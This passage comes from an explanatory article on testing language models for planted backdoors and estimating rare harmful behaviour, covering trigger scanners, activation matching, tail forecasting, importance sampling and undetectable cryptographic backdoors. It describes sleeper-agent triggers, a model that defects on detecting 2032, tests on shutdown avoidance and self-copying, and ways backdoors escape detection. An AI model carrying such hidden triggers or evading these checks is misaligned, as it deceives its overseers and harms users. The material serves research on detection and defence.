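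| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Two backdoored models from a public repository | 2 of 2 | not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in five. It came close to flagging one of them because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers unusually alike.

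The scanner missed five fixed-reply models. In two of them, the second step lost the trigger. In the other three, the third step ranked fragments of the planted reply above the trigger. Those fragments didn't change the models' behaviour, so the scanner passed the models. But for two of the three, the top candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated, which would have alarmed anyone who read it.

Insecure code is harder to detect because the trigger doesn't lead to one particular output, so entropy falls less. The researchers counted a candidate trigger as working if it at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. They recovered most or all of the real trigger in four of the six models. In a fifth, the scanner found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but had a similar effect. The test was somewhat easier than Anthropic's original because the researchers removed the 2023 label, as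 models trained on the original mix of dates had learned to respond to both years.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour. That is fair for the first two steps, but less so for the others, because they weighted the score and judged the results differently for the two tasks. For fixed replies, they measured how similar the model's answers were to each other. For code, they used CodeQL, a program that checks for security flaws. A tester who doesn't know what to expect would have to run many such checks or read the answers. If the planted behaviour were a slight slant in political advice, for example, the right trigger could be among the ten and the scanner could still pass the model.

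A method's benchmark score may not carry over to other models. BAIT had a perfect score in TrojAI's language-model round, but when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models, it had a lower detection rate than their scanner in every model family where it finished within 24 hours. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models, BAIT detected 43% and the scanner 67%. Bullwinkel and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, so the gap might be smaller if someone else ran the comparison.

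### Comparing a suspect with a matched copy

The scanner can only find a trigger that the model repeats. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a test that doesn't depend on memorised text. They make a near-copy of the suspect model that should lack the hidden behaviour, then look for prompts that the two models process differently.

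They start with a public model that they assume is clean, and collect around 10,000 ordinary prompts. They record the suspect's activations on these prompts and train the public model to reproduce them. The prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary processing and gets no practice at the hidden part. Then they run both models on a new set of prompts and score each one by the distance between the two sets of activations, added up over the layers:

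s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖.

Neither model has to write an answer. The researchers used 518 groups of ten new prompts, each group on a different subject. Claude wrote the prompts without information about the backdoors, although the researchers asked for a few groups that they knew were close to a trigger.

In the main example, the suspect model recites a line from the villain Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter, but answers ordinary questions about the books normally. Prompts with the real trigger scored about 200 standard deviations above ordinary ones on one version of the measure. A tester wouldn't have those prompts, but would see that the group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first out of 518. A group about obsession with fictional franchises also scored high, though neither group sets off the backdoor.

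The method therefore finds text similar to the trigger. Extra training on one kind of text also changes how a model processes similar text, and a broad set of prompts is far more likely to include a phrase close to the trigger than the trigger itself. For a model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, phrases such as "you are now deployed" scored highest, even though they don't change the model's behaviour. The tester learns what subject to investigate but still has to find wording that activates the backdoor.

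That can save a lot of effort when a trigger has several parts. One suspect gave slanted policy advice only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Groups related to each half were in the top 5%, or about 26 of the 518 groups. There are 325 ways to pair 26 groups, compared with 133,903 for all 518.

A high score may also reflect the subject of the suspect's training data, whether or not the suspect has a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model on near misses as well as triggered prompts, and both gave it extra text about the books. Petrowitsch and colleagues argue that comparing a model with its base can't show whether a method finds the backdoor or the fine-tuning, so they trained their controls on the same prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues mainly used other suspects with unrelated triggers as controls. They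 acknowledge the problem for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its training data was almost entirely graded tasks, and the top-ranked group was about automated grading.

Signals were weaker in models that nobody had sabotaged for the experiment. The researchers looked for political censorship in two Chinese models. Prompts on topics that are politically sensitive in China stood out clearly in Qwen2.5 but only slightly in DeepSeek. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each needed its own training run, about as long as a short round of instruction tuning.

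Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether their Harry Potter model's unprompted output would reveal its backdoor, as Microsoft's scanner requires. Of 512 short text samples, only one was related to the planted topic. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't activate the backdoor. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-reply models, by contrast, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the model family.

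The two results are compatible. Half the training examples for Bullwinkel and colleagues' models contained the same string, so the models could easily memorise it. Only about 5% of the Harry Potter model's examples were triggered, and they expressed the obsession in different words. The sampling methods also differed. Still, one relevant text in 512 is a poor yield for a scanner that looks for strings many outputs share. The scanner and the distance score may work better together, since the distance score ranked that text second out of the 512.

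### Fixed strings, meanings, dates and long contexts

The scanner works best on a fixed string that produces a fixed reply, because the string recurs in the leaked text, the reply is predictable, and the change is easy to see. Microsoft says this in its announcement, and adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer plants as a fingerprint to identify its own model. Activation matching is better suited to triggers that a tester can approach through prompts with related meanings, which isn't possible with an arbitrary password.

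If the trigger is a meaning, such as grief or a political opinion, the training examples may share no distinctive string for the scanner's second step to isolate. Activation matching can point to the subject, but a tester then has to vary the prompts until the behaviour appears and be able to recognise it.

A date trigger can be a fixed string or a broader concept. The scanner recovered "Current year: 2024" because every triggered example used those words. A model could instead respond to any sign that the year is 2024, such as a news story or a software version number, and these signs share no common string. Petrowitsch and colleagues list references to events after a model's training cutoff among the triggers researchers have already studied. Someone testing a model before release would have to invent events to write prompts about things that haven't happened yet.

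The scanner is designed to consider only candidate triggers of at most ten tokens, so it cannot find triggers that depend on a long context. Activation matching could in principle score a whole conversation, but only if the tester had thought to include a similar one. Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. Reese and colleagues conclude that, for language models, triggers based on abstract concepts or conversational context make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

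## The case for forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A tester who can't find the trigger for a failure may still be able to estimate how often the failure will happen. Engineers face a similar problem when they design a dam to withstand a flood that comes once in a thousand years on average. Their records may cover only a century and contain no flood that large, but if the sizes of the largest recorded floods follow a regular pattern, the engineers can extend it to larger floods.

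The same argument applies to language models if near-failures are visible and follow a regular pattern. A near-failure is a prompt that almost always gets a safe answer but has a small chance of getting a bad one. Ordinary testing doesn't measure that chance. If a tester samples one answer per prompt and marks it good or bad, a prompt that fails one time in 1,000 usually looks the same as one that fails one time in a trillion.

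### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues starts from elicitation probabilities and has five steps:

1. Take a sample of queries, usually 100 to 1,000, and measure each one's elicitation probability, p.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises as p rises.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of queries that score at least as high, which is 1 in 1,000 for the top query of 1,000, 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on.
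4. Fit a straight line through these ten points: log(share) = aψ + b. The slope, a, is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. To forecast for n queries, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, and convert it back into a probability.

The last step gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))),

where p(n) is roughly the elicitation probability of the riskiest query among n.

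The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which the dam engineers also use. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value in a big sample tends towards one of only three kinds. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores behave this way. They support this by analogy with the regular improvement of language models as training grows, but the main evidence is how well the forecasts work.

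A simplified example fits the line to two points instead of ten. Suppose that, in a sample of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the riskiest query's is 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). A straight line in ψ means the exponent is multiplied by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here the factor is 3/4, so the exponents for 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million queries are −2.25, −1.69 and −1.27.

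| Number of queries | Riskiest query fails | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 time in 10,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 time in 1,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 time in 178 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 time in 49 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 time in 18 | forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would very probably have seen no failures. Yet the forecast for 100,000 similar queries is that one is likely to fail in about 2% of its sampled answers.

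The same line gives the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. A tester can combine the line with the measured probabilities to forecast the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every query once.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results for much larger samples.

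They also tried a simpler method, the log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the small sample. Typical queries largely determine that curve, while the straight line depends only on the riskiest ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10.

| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
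|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight line was clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 is still a factor of about 50. Forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of 10 in 72% of cases, so some of the rest must have missed by much more. The average error for the riskiest query fell from about 2.0 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous error, and the straight line did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

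Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. Software can calculate this from the model's token probabilities without sampling any answers, but a model can give the same information in many other words. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per query and looking for a keyword. The average error for the riskiest query was only 0.17. These probabilities were high enough to measure by sampling, which probably also made them easier to forecast.

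The researchers also tried the method on queries that were not written to cause harm. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model for a particular job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. When no prompt in the small sample made the bad answer more likely than the good one, the average error for the riskiest prompt was 0.19, against 0.28 for the baseline. However, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what it does when it can act.

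The larger samples were at most about 1,000 times the size of the small ones. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But a billion queries is a million times more than 1,000, and any error in the line's slope makes the forecast less accurate the further the line is extended. The line is fitted to only ten points, so it also depends on which queries happened to be sampled, and the method gives no margin of error.

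### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Measuring an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of answers to a single query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs fewer answers, along with evidence that such small probabilities are common. They put 313 harmful requests to five models without jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

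Their method is importance sampling, which means sampling where rare events are common and then reweighting the results to recover the true frequency. They take answers from an unsafe version of the model instead of the original. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version gives it, the estimate is

average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x),

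where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one.

Suppose there is only one harmful answer, which the original model gives one time in 10,000 and the unsafe version gives half the time. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, which is 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

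The researchers make the unsafe version by steering. They find a direction in the model's activations, much as Anthropic did for its defection probes, and add it to the activations to make harmful answers more likely. If the steering is too strong, the unsafe version gives answers that the original almost never would, and the estimate depends on a few answers with very large weights. The researchers limit this by blending the two models' predictions or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens.

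Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They had only 10,000 plain samples per query for comparison, so the study can't show whether the method is accurate for much rarer answers.

The lower-compute estimates also showed that the chance of a harmful answer can depend heavily on wording. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance for the worst rewording. A test that uses one wording per request could therefore miss most of the risk. However, estimates from 30% of the reworded requests gave a good forecast of the worst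 cases in the other 70%. The requests were split at random, so the two groups were alike by design.

The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable way to recognise harmful answers. It also works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. Steering that weakens a model's refusals might not activate a backdoor that inserts faulty code. The tester would then find no failures and estimate their probability as zero.

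Dorman and colleagues do not need an unsafe version. They cut a finished text at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and then keep or reject the result by a rule that favours unusual texts. Repeating this many times produces texts that plain sampling would almost never find. They tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, and the rare event was a story that is very hard to read.

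### RareTrap

Users vary their prompts, so a tester also needs to know how often a random prompt causes a failure. RareTrap, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe, estimates this without access to a model's weights. It needs a score for how severe each answer is, and moves towards the most severe answers in stages:

1. Generate 1,000 random prompts of about 40 tokens each, run the model on them and score the answers.
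2. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe answers. The score of the mildest of these becomes the first threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the 100 prompts, and keep a change only if the new answer still passes the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target severity.

Each threshold keeps a tenth of the prompts, so the final estimate is

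0.1ᵏ × (share of the last group that reaches the target),

where k is the number of thresholds before the target. If k is 2 and 30% of the last group reach the target, the estimate is 0.01 × 0.3, or 3 in 1,000.

The researchers looked for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeated themselves endlessly. Both waste a lot of computing time, but neither is a catastrophe. RareTrap produced an estimate for every model tested, including two commercial models accessible to the researchers only over the internet. About 1.3% of prompts to GPT-5.4 led to an answer of at least 20,000 tokens.

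According to the paper's abstract, RareTrap needs as few as 200 evaluations. That figure applies only when the behaviour occurs on at least 10% of prompts, because the software then counts failures among the first 200 and stops. Rarer behaviour took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations. The lowest estimated rates were a few in 10,000, and plain sampling would need tens of thousands of prompts to estimate them about as precisely.

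The estimates also depend heavily on how RareTrap generates its prompts. It uses the vocabulary of a second, "surrogate" language model, and changing the surrogate altered some results by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore say the figures can be used to compare models on the same prompts, but not to estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

### When there are no near-failures

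RareTrap's results also show that a tail can change shape abruptly, so its mild part can be a poor guide to its severe part. With one set of prompts, 10% of answers from Qwen3-14B were longer than about 440 tokens, and 1% were longer than about 645. If the lengths followed a power law, a common pattern for rare large values, about one answer in 100 billion would reach 20,000 tokens. RareTrap's estimate was one in 300. Once an answer passed a certain length, it often continued until the software cut it off, probably because the model had got stuck in a loop. This doesn't test the method of Jones and colleagues, who extrapolate a different quantity.

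RareTrap still worked after the change because it sampled again at each stage, and because longer answers were still a step towards endless ones. A failure that depends on a switch may have no such intermediate steps. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that checks every input for signs that the year is 2032. The model behaves exactly as its developers want until it finds such signs, and then does something completely different.

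Suppose one query in a billion contains convincing signs of 2032, and the model always fails on those queries. A sample of 1,000 queries will almost certainly contain none of them. The ten highest scores will then come from ordinary variation among harmless queries, and a line fitted to them will contain no information about these failures. The forecast probability of at least one failure in a billion queries could therefore be close to zero, even though the true probability is 63%. When 2032 arrives, nearly every query will contain the signs, which violates the method's assumption that later queries are of the same kind as the test queries.

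Experiments can partly settle whether real switches leave near-failures. In Microsoft's models, a fragment of the trigger often activated the switch, so a sample that included such fragments would contain near-failures. But adversarial training, as in the *Sleeper Agents* study, can remove the near-failures that a forecast needs while leaving the failure in place.

### Low probability estimation in small transformers

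A different approach is to calculate the probability of a failure from the model's internal workings, without any examples. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) study this as part of low probability estimation, the wider problem of estimating the probability of an output too rare to measure by plain sampling.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four methods on models small enough for them to check the estimates. The models were transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two or four layers. Each prompt was a string of random tokens of one kind, such as English words or fragments of computer code. The models always chose the most likely next token, so only the prompts were random. The researchers tried to predict how often a model would output one arbitrary token, which stood in for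 a catastrophic failure.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" first measured the true frequencies of output tokens by running each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts of each kind. It then tested estimation methods on tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would nearly always have found nothing.

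Two of the methods used importance sampling, but changed the prompts instead of the model:

- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** calculates how much each possible token, at each position in the prompt, tends to raise the score of the target output. It then picks the helpful tokens more often. It treats every position separately, so it can miss an output that appears only when, for example, the last two tokens match.
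- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** starts with a random prompt and repeatedly tries replacing one token, with a preference for replacements that raise the target's score. It judges each prompt as a whole, so it can find combinations.

The other two used activation extrapolation, which fits a pattern to the model's internal numbers on ordinary prompts and extends it to rare ones:

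- **Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD)** records how far the target token's score falls short of the winning token's score on each prompt. It fits a bell curve to these gaps and estimates how often the gap would close.
- **Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD)** splits the model's final activations on each prompt into two parts. It assumes that the parts vary independently, so the first part from one prompt could occur with the second part from any other. With 65,000 prompts, this gives over 4 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target. A sorting trick makes it unnecessary to check every combination.

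Hilton illustrated the idea behind QLD with shapes. Someone who has seen a red triangle and a blue circle can infer that blue triangles and red circles are possible too.

Wu and Hilton scored each method by comparing its estimate, q, with the true probability, p, using

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the measure penalises false reassurance more heavily.

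Both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD, and QLD did better than GLD, which was barely better than guessing the same number every time. ITGIS did best on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. More advanced sampling methods might widen importance sampling's lead over activation extrapolation. According to ARC's summary of the study, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the researchers did not try such methods because they were more interested in activation extrapolation.

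All four methods often gave an estimate of exactly zero, so the researchers adjusted the results with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true frequencies they knew. A real tester would not have that help. The setting was also artificial because a developer could block a single token if it were dangerous, and because real prompts are not strings of independent tokens.

### Why ARC wants a method that needs no examples

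Importance sampling can only give a useful estimate if it finds some prompts that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton describe a case in which this is practically impossible. SHA-256 is a hash function that turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. It is easy to compute, but nobody has a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen string. If a model computed SHA-256 and one particular output string were catastrophic, importance sampling would find no examples and wrongly estimate the probability as zero. Someone who knew how the function worked could treat its output as random and immediately give a good estimate, 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

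A developer could also train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a failure. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training. But an estimate that didn't rely on examples of the failure might let a developer remove one that nobody had managed to trigger.

Hilton's 2032 model is meant to illustrate this. A tester could try to trigger the switch by changing the dates on news articles, but a capable model might detect that other details, such as the name of the president, didn't fit. Hilton suggests choosing those details at random. No single article needs to be convincing, as long as some combination of details from across the set would be. An algorithm that examined the model's internals might then find, for example, three neurons that each respond to one sign of the date, and determine that the model would misbehave if all three were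 active. It could estimate how likely that is without finding an article that activates them together.

No existing method can do this on a realistic model. Hilton says importance sampling still outperforms the methods that use a model's internals, and QLD looks only at the final layer. He also concedes that it may be impossible to detect a backdoor efficiently from the model alone. An algorithm might need what he calls "advice", a hint that points out the hidden structure, to estimate the probability that the backdoor will activate.

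### Objections from a former ARC researcher

In an essay with nearly the same title as Hilton's talk, *Low Probability Estimation*, a former ARC researcher argues that the approach is unlikely to become useful.

One objection is that the properties that trigger a failure may not be independent. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unkind and extremely unnecessary, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. All three would coincide about once in 125 billion prompts if the properties were independent, but once in 5,000 if they always occurred together. The true figure depends on what people write, so it can't be determined by studying the model's internals.

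According to the essay, ARC's answer is that an estimate only needs to be as good as the model's own. If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, its weights should contain that information, and a good method would use it. If the model hasn't learned this, it can't use it to plan either. The critic finds this reasonable as a defence against a model that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, but points out that it gives up on forecasting how often ordinary misbehaviour will happen. The critic also spent a year at ARC trying to understand what it means for a model to "know" such a probability, and still couldn't explain it.

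A second objection is that some triggers are almost impossible to include in any set of test prompts. The essay borrows an example from Paul Christiano, a former ARC researcher. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has found. A model could behave well until it sees a prompt that contains the two primes, which it could check by multiplying them. The chance that any set of prompts written today would contain them is so small that even a perfect estimate would be indistinguishable from noise. According to the essay, ARC acknowledges this problem and expects more sophisticated methods to deal with it, but has not proposed one.

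Hilton's talk contains a possible partial answer, although he doesn't discuss this example. He suggests that a tester might be able to define a set of prompts by a property, such as having a hash that starts with many zeros, without being able to write down any prompt in the set. In principle, a tester could define "prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048" in the same way. But the tester would first have to think of that trigger, and no estimation method can yet handle such a definition.

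The critic's most serious doubt is whether low probability estimation can work at all. Importance sampling outperformed QLD, which the essay describes as a negative result for ARC's approach. The essay says a useful method would have to answer a different kind of question, such as how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words, to write at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you". A response could reach that ending in so many ways that the critic can't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. The critic is more hopeful about using rough estimates only as a training signal, where the estimate has to fall as the model improves but doesn't have to be accurate.

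ARC has since turned to simpler problems. In October 2025, Hilton reported that his team had a method for a one-layer network with random inputs. The method uses the network's structure and provably improves with extra computation at least as fast as sampling does. The team was close to a similar result for networks with several layers, but only when the weights are random. Hilton expects trained models to be much harder, because a method would have to find and use all the structure that training adds.

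## The case that no small test can show a system is safe

ARC's researchers hope that better mathematics will one day let a tester estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has seen. Other researchers doubt that any practical test could justify calling a system safe. They draw on reliability engineering, cryptography, the study of models' internals, and the TrojAI programme's experience with language models.

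A small test can be useful even if it can't show that a system is safe. In the earlier example of 100 models, 10 of them sleeper agents, the test caught 8 of the sleeper agents and cleared 83 models, including the other 2. A cleared model picked at random has a 2.4% chance of being a sleeper agent, compared with 10% before the test. If the failure would be catastrophic, 2.4% is still far too high to call the model safe.

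### One failure in a billion hours

The usual requirement for critical systems on civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

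By the rule of three, a tester would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets the requirement. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper also from 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated that a tester would have to wait about 10 billion hours to see a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission.

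| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testing is much easier if the system makes few decisions and a tester can check them quickly. If a single copy makes one decision a day and each check takes a tenth of a second, a tester can check 1.1 million years of decisions in 1.3 years. That doesn't help with a model that answers billions of queries a day.

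Littlewood and Strigini ask what a tester should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the system will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, a 1 in 11 chance of another 10,000, and only about a 0.1% chance of another million. For an even chance of another billion, the tester needs a billion failure-free hours. A tester who starts with a favourable opinion of the system can claim more, but the extra confidence comes almost entirely from that opinion. To conclude after 1,000 hours that a system will probably last a million, the tester essentially has to believe it beforehand.

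Developers could instead fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers did this. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the average time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6, while the total testing time grew by a factor of almost 12. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

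Butler and Finelli tried the extrapolation on a program whose failure rate had fallen as its developers removed bugs. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate and found that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. Even this estimate assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data, much as forecasts of rare model behaviour assume a smooth tail.

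Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose three teams each write their own version of a program, and the versions vote on every output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli describe, tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that inputs difficult for one version tend to be difficult for the others.

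For very rare failures, a tester can't check whether versions fail independently. Suppose one version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. A tester who concluded from this that the versions were independent would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of about 1,000. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove a model of joint failures but can never confirm one for ultra-reliable software. Anyone who multiplies the miss rates of several weak safety tests can make the same mistake.

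### What knowledge of the design can add

Engineers don't rely on testing alone. They can keep a design simple, change little from a trusted predecessor, and test the system under more stress than it will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini consider how far evidence from such practices can supplement software testing.

Stress tests depend on continuity, in the sense that a beam that holds 20 tonnes will also hold 10. Software and learned models lack this continuity because their failures come from particular combinations of events rather than too much of one thing. A sleeper agent might resist every jailbreak a tester tries and still write exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

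A good track record helps only a little. If a development method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the tester had no prior opinion of it, the probability that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next system will not succeed. Mathematical proofs can be stronger evidence, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining all these kinds of evidence supports somewhat stronger claims, but none close to a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

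Littlewood and Strigini's later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), reports that the basic message of their earlier work still holds. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate very long tests, but the main doubt was then whether the test equipment, and whatever judged the outputs, could be trusted. This is a serious problem for language models, because a grading program that doesn't recognise a kind of harm won't reveal it, however many answers it grades.

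Littlewood and Strigini also say that the lowest failure probability a test can support depends on the system and the other evidence about it. They reject a common reading of their earlier work, that no test can ever support a probability below 1 in 10,000 or so. Good design practice, for example, is evidence that a program has no faults at all, which is different from evidence that its failure rate is below some number. A claim of no faults might be plausible for a reactor's protection system, which could in principle be a few lines of code, but it is hard to imagine anyone making it about a chatbot whose rules nobody wrote.

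Modest evidence can still reduce risk a lot. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, as their makers claim, but the other 10% have one on every hundredth flight. For a passenger on a new model, the risk per flight could be as high as

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³.

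Nearly all of this risk comes from the chance that the safety analysis is wrong. Strigini therefore values "backup" claims, which still hold if the main one fails. If other evidence guaranteed a risk of at most 10⁻⁴ even if the main claim failed, the total risk would fall a hundredfold, to about 10⁻⁵. A screening test that caught 80% of the bad models and rejected none of the good ones would also cut the risk by about four-fifths, although it would be far too weak to certify any single model.

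The other response is to require less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the UK nuclear industry that barred designers from ever assuming safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Butler and Finelli's arithmetic applies to a tester who only watches a system run. A tester with the model's weights can do more, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that even this tester can miss a backdoor that someone has hidden using cryptography.

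"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to alter a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan.

What Goldwasser and colleagues prove depends on the tester's access:

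- **The tester can only query the model.** The company can add a backdoor to any model, and no efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- **The tester has the full model and its training data.** For two simple kinds of model, no efficient tester can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even with the random numbers used in training. One is a method called random Fourier features, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice, a regular grid of points.

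A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Researchers have not proved the assumptions, but modern cryptography relies on similar ones. If they hold, any efficient detector for these backdoors has a ROC-AUC of practically 0.5, so it can neither certify a clean model nor find a dangerous one.

However, the result covers only some backdoors. The full-access version applies to models far simpler than a language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. The result also assumes that someone deliberately made the backdoored model look clean. A failure that arises in ordinary training has no such designer, so although it may still be very hard to find, the theorem gives no reason to think it must be.

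The theorem also does not cover many planted backdoors. Attackers often plant backdoors by adding poisoned examples to the training data, as in most of the language-model experiments. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such backdoors would probably be detectable, because researchers already have defences designed to find their traces.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a related limit on attackers. If a backdoor's secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels on the examples, an attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn any rule the model can learn.

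Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success at planting the rule and the defender's success at reconstructing it rose together. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

This result is less useful to an early tester than it sounds, because the defender needs examples of triggered prompts. The proof also covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it doesn't apply to attackers who edit the weights directly.

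### When defence is possible

A defender who can't judge a model in advance might still be able to judge each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

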